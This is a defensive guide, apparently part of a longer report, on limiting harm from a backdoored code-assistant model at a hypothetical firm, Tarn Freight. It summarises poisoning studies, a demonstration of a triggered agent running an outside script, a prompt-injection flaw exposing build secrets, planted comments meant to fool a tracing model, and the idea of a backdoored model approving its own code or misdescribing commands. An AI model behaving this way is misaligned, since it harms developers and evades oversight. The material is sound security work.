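The available evidence suggests that full admission checks for models are rare, though no survey appears to show how many organisations check models before deployment. The abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a DevConf.CZ talk from June 2026, says that companies sign container images but "almost never" sign AI models. Red Hat, which sells products that address the problem, claims that nobody signs adapter files or scans them for malware. That can't be literally true, since Hugging Face scans uploads and NVIDIA signs its models. Google uses provenance records to secure its own AI supply chain and is extending its long-standing deployment checks to models, but few companies have comparable systems to build on.

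## What limits the damage if a backdoored model gets through?

A backdoored model could pass every check in Tarn Freight's release process, so the company also needs to limit the harm it could do. The model might suggest insecure code that a developer accepts. If the assistant can run commands, the model might also make it run a harmful one without anyone's approval. Code review and automatic scans catch only some insecure code. Restricting what the assistant can access is more dependable against harmful commands, because it works even if nobody knows about the backdoor.

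### Most developers accepted poisoned code

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested whether developers notice when an assistant has been poisoned to suggest insecure code. They recruited 30 professional developers, 12 of whom worked mainly in security, and divided them into three groups of ten. One group used an assistant that wrote code from a description, another used one that completed code as they typed, and the third had no AI tool. Both assistants ran on a poisoned model, but the developers didn't know this. Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address.

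The table gives the share of developers in each group whose code had a given weakness. The figures in brackets include only those whose weakness came from a poisoned suggestion.

| Weakness | Code-writing assistant | Completion assistant | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
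| System command open to attack | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

The completion assistant did less harm, partly because its users tended to search the web first and paste in an example, leaving it nothing to complete. The poisoning did not change the overall share of insecure database queries, since nine in ten developers made that mistake without any AI tool.

Security specialists did no better overall. None of the eight who had an assistant used a secure encryption key, and most said they had focused on getting the code to work in the time available. One specialist had chosen a secure encryption mode but accepted the assistant's weak one while trying to fix an unrelated error.

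These groups were small, and nobody reviewed the code afterwards, though a colleague normally would. The tools also date from 2023, and current assistants are more like the code-writing tool than the completion tool, so the higher acceptance rates are probably more relevant.

Developers also missed planted weaknesses in a newer study. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) interfered with ChatGPT's answers through a compromised account or a malicious browser extension, without changing the model. Of 21 participants with experience in programming and security, 17 did not notice the vulnerabilities. A company that finds strange code from its assistant should therefore check the accounts and extensions involved as well as the model.

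Developers also write plenty of insecure code when nobody is attacking them, so a planted weakness can pass for an ordinary mistake. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one Java security task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code but did not make that code significantly more secure. The developers knew the researchers would assess security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many didn't realise their finished code was insecure.

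### What reviews and scans catch

Code review matters more when an assistant writes the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, who seemed to have shifted from thinking about security while writing code to thinking about it during review. If the reviewer is in a hurry, it might not be considered at all.

Static analysis is a useful backup check for familiar mistakes. Common tools have rules for all four weaknesses in the table, so a scan before each merge would probably have caught many instances of them. But scans only help if someone acts on the results. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports on Semgrep scans of 675 proposed code changes that AI tools wrote for security purposes. For the coding tool Cursor, Semgrep raised security alerts on 11.1% of the changes that projects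 accepted and 20.0% of those they rejected. Some alerts were presumably false, so the share of accepted changes with real vulnerabilities may be lower.

Static analysis still tends to miss disguised code and absent permission checks. An AI reviewer may do better, but it can correctly flag code as vulnerable while misidentifying the flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) separates a reviewer's verdict (whether a change is vulnerable) from its diagnosis (what the vulnerability is). Suppose an AI reviewer flags a function in "customs-payments" as vulnerable because of a slow text search. The verdict is right, since the function lacks a permission check, but the developer fixes only the search and merges the code with the check still missing. Tarn Freight should therefore require the reviewer to name the flaw and show how someone could exploit it. The reviewer should also use a different model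 from the assistant, because a backdoored model might approve its own code.

Better software design can make a missing permission check much less dangerous. Tarn Freight could set up "customs-payments" to refuse every request unless a central list gives the user permission. A function without its own check would then still refuse anyone not on the list. The model could still suggest a change to the list, but the list would be one short file, and a security engineer would have to approve any change to it.

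### Limits that work for any trigger

An agent with a backdoor runs the attacker's command with the permissions it already has. The damage therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do, as The Hacker News reports in its account of Lazarus, Microsoft's neuron-editing technique. Microsoft's November 2026 guidance, which Pogorelec summarises, recommends four limits that are ordinary security practice:

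| Limit | How Tarn Freight could apply it | What a backdoor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the permissions the agent needs | Give the agent its own account, which can propose changes to one repository but not approve them | Leak or spoil code in that repository |
| Isolated execution | Run its commands in a temporary container without the developer's files or passwords | Write harmful code that someone runs elsewhere |
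| Restricted outbound traffic | Allow connections only to listed servers, such as the internal package store | Send data through a listed server |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Ask a person before the agent changes permissions or affects anything outside the container | Get past an inattentive approver |

These limits apply to the agent's actions, whatever triggers them. In one demonstration of Lazarus, an agent worked normally on a server problem until a connection error appeared, then downloaded and ran an outside script. A firewall that allowed only listed servers would have blocked the download, even if the trigger had been a date or the name "customs-payments".

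The limits also help when the model is sound but something it reads misleads it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) describes a flaw in a version of Anthropic's coding agent that runs inside a project's automatic build process. The agent could expose the passwords and keys stored there when it handled untrusted content from GitHub. Denying the agent access to those secrets would have prevented this.

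Approval is probably the weakest of the four limits, because people stop reading requests that arrive all day. Microsoft counts running commands as a high-impact action, but if each of Tarn Freight's 400 developers used an agent that ran 50 commands a day, approving every command would mean 20,000 requests a day. The company could instead let the agent work freely inside its container and require approval only for actions that affect something outside it. The approver should see the exact command, since a backdoored model could describe it misleadingly.

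Isolation has a gap too, because the agent's code eventually leaves the container, and a harmful test file could then run on a developer's laptop or a build server. Those machines need similar limits, at least until somebody has reviewed the code. The company has to enforce all these limits from outside the agent, because an agent that can edit its own settings could switch them off.

### Recalling a bad model

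Suppose a developer notices that the assistant keeps leaving out the permission check in "customs-payments", and the team reproduces the problem. It could respond as follows:

1. Withdraw the model by its hash. The admission rule will then refuse to start it, but the rule doesn't affect servers that are already running, so the team has to stop those separately. It should keep one isolated copy for the investigation.
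2. Switch developers to the previous version or the base model, but test it in "customs-payments" first. The previous version may have trained on the same poisoned code.
3. Find every copy and descendant. Server logs and registry records show which machines loaded the hash. Lineage records show which merged and compressed models contain the same adapter, including any copies on laptops.
4. Check what the assistant did on those machines. If it ran an unexplained command, or if nobody kept a log of its commands, the team should replace every password and key it could have reached, and rebuild the machine.
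5. List the code that the model helped write, and review it.

The last step can take the longest. At 20,000 requests a day, a model used for six weeks would have answered about 600,000. If the company logged each request with the model's hash, the repository and the file, the team could start with the requests from "customs-payments". If there were 600 of them, checking the resulting code at five minutes per request would take about 50 hours. Without such a log, the team would have to review every change that the assistant's users made to that repository in those six weeks.

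Reviewers should search the whole repository for code that lacks the check, because developers may have copied or rewritten the model's suggestions. If the team finds other triggers, it will have to review other repositories too.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its training data

The team also needs to find the examples that taught the model this behaviour. CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, published in July, starts from a single bad completion and searches the fine-tuning data for its likely source. It works in three stages:

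1. A large language model studies the prompt and the bad completion, and writes a "fingerprint" that describes the unsafe behaviour and the forms it could take.
2. A smaller model compares the unsafe code with every function in the training data and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
3. The large language model reads each of those files and decides whether it shows the same unsafe behaviour as the fingerprint.

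In the second stage, the score for a training file d is

H(c, d) = max sim(f(c), f(dᵢ)), taken over all functions dᵢ in the file

where c is the unsafe code, f turns code into a list of numbers, and sim is the cosine similarity of two such lists. Because only the best-matching function counts, an attacker can't hide a poisoned function by surrounding it with harmless ones.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned code completion models on 80,000 clean Python files plus 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs several versions of each example. They tested eight attacks with three types of vulnerability.

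| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Poisoned files missed | 0–3% |
| Clean files wrongly flagged | 25–72 of 80,000 |
| Attack success rate before removing the flagged files | 17–89% |
| Attack success rate afterwards | 3% or less |
| Time per bad completion | Up to 47 seconds |
| Cost per bad completion | $0.33 |

The false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but clean files outnumber poisoned ones by so much that more than half of the flagged files were clean in the tests with 20 poisoned files. No more than about 92 files were flagged, so an engineer could read them all in a day or two. Removing a few dozen clean files from the training data would do little harm anyway.

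Most of the ten older tracing methods in the comparison missed more than half of the poisoned files in most tests. CodeTracer still worked when attackers knew how it worked and padded their functions with irrelevant code or added comments telling the language model to ignore them. It also remained accurate in a test with eight million clean files.

CodeTracer succeeds where filters fail partly because it starts from an example of a bad completion, while a filter has to find poisoned code without information about the attacker's goal. In the same study, CodeQL failed to find disguised code, and a detector based on a language model was also ineffective. But CodeTracer can't be used until somebody notices a bad completion, and the experiments with developers suggest that this could take a long time.

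CodeTracer might also work poorly on the backdoor in "customs-payments". The tests used vulnerabilities with recognisable code, such as a setting that switches off certificate checks. A missing permission check leaves no such code to match, and many harmless functions also lack one because they don't need it. Tarn Freight's routing language would be another difficulty, because the model that compares functions wasn't trained on it. The team should therefore test the method on planted examples first.

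The method needs only the training data and the bad completion, so a customer who fine-tunes a closed model could use it too. But Gao and colleagues assume that the base model is clean and the report is honest. Someone could invent a bad completion to get a colleague's code removed. Gao and colleagues recommend that a person screen the reports, and Tarn Freight can do this by trying to reproduce each reported completion on its isolated copy of the withdrawn model.

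### Retraining from a trusted snapshot

Once the team has found the poisoned examples, the version history shows when they entered the company's code and under whose account. The safest starting point is the last data snapshot from before that date. If this would lose too much recent work, the team can use a newer snapshot without the flagged files. It should also leave out everything else from the same account until it knows whether the account's owner or a thief added those files. The export script should also skip any unreviewed code that the withdrawn model helped write.

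The team should train a new adapter on a verified copy of the base model. Continuing from the old adapter would save some time, but further training on clean data often leaves part of a backdoor in place. The new model then goes through the full release process, with the newly discovered trigger added to the tests.
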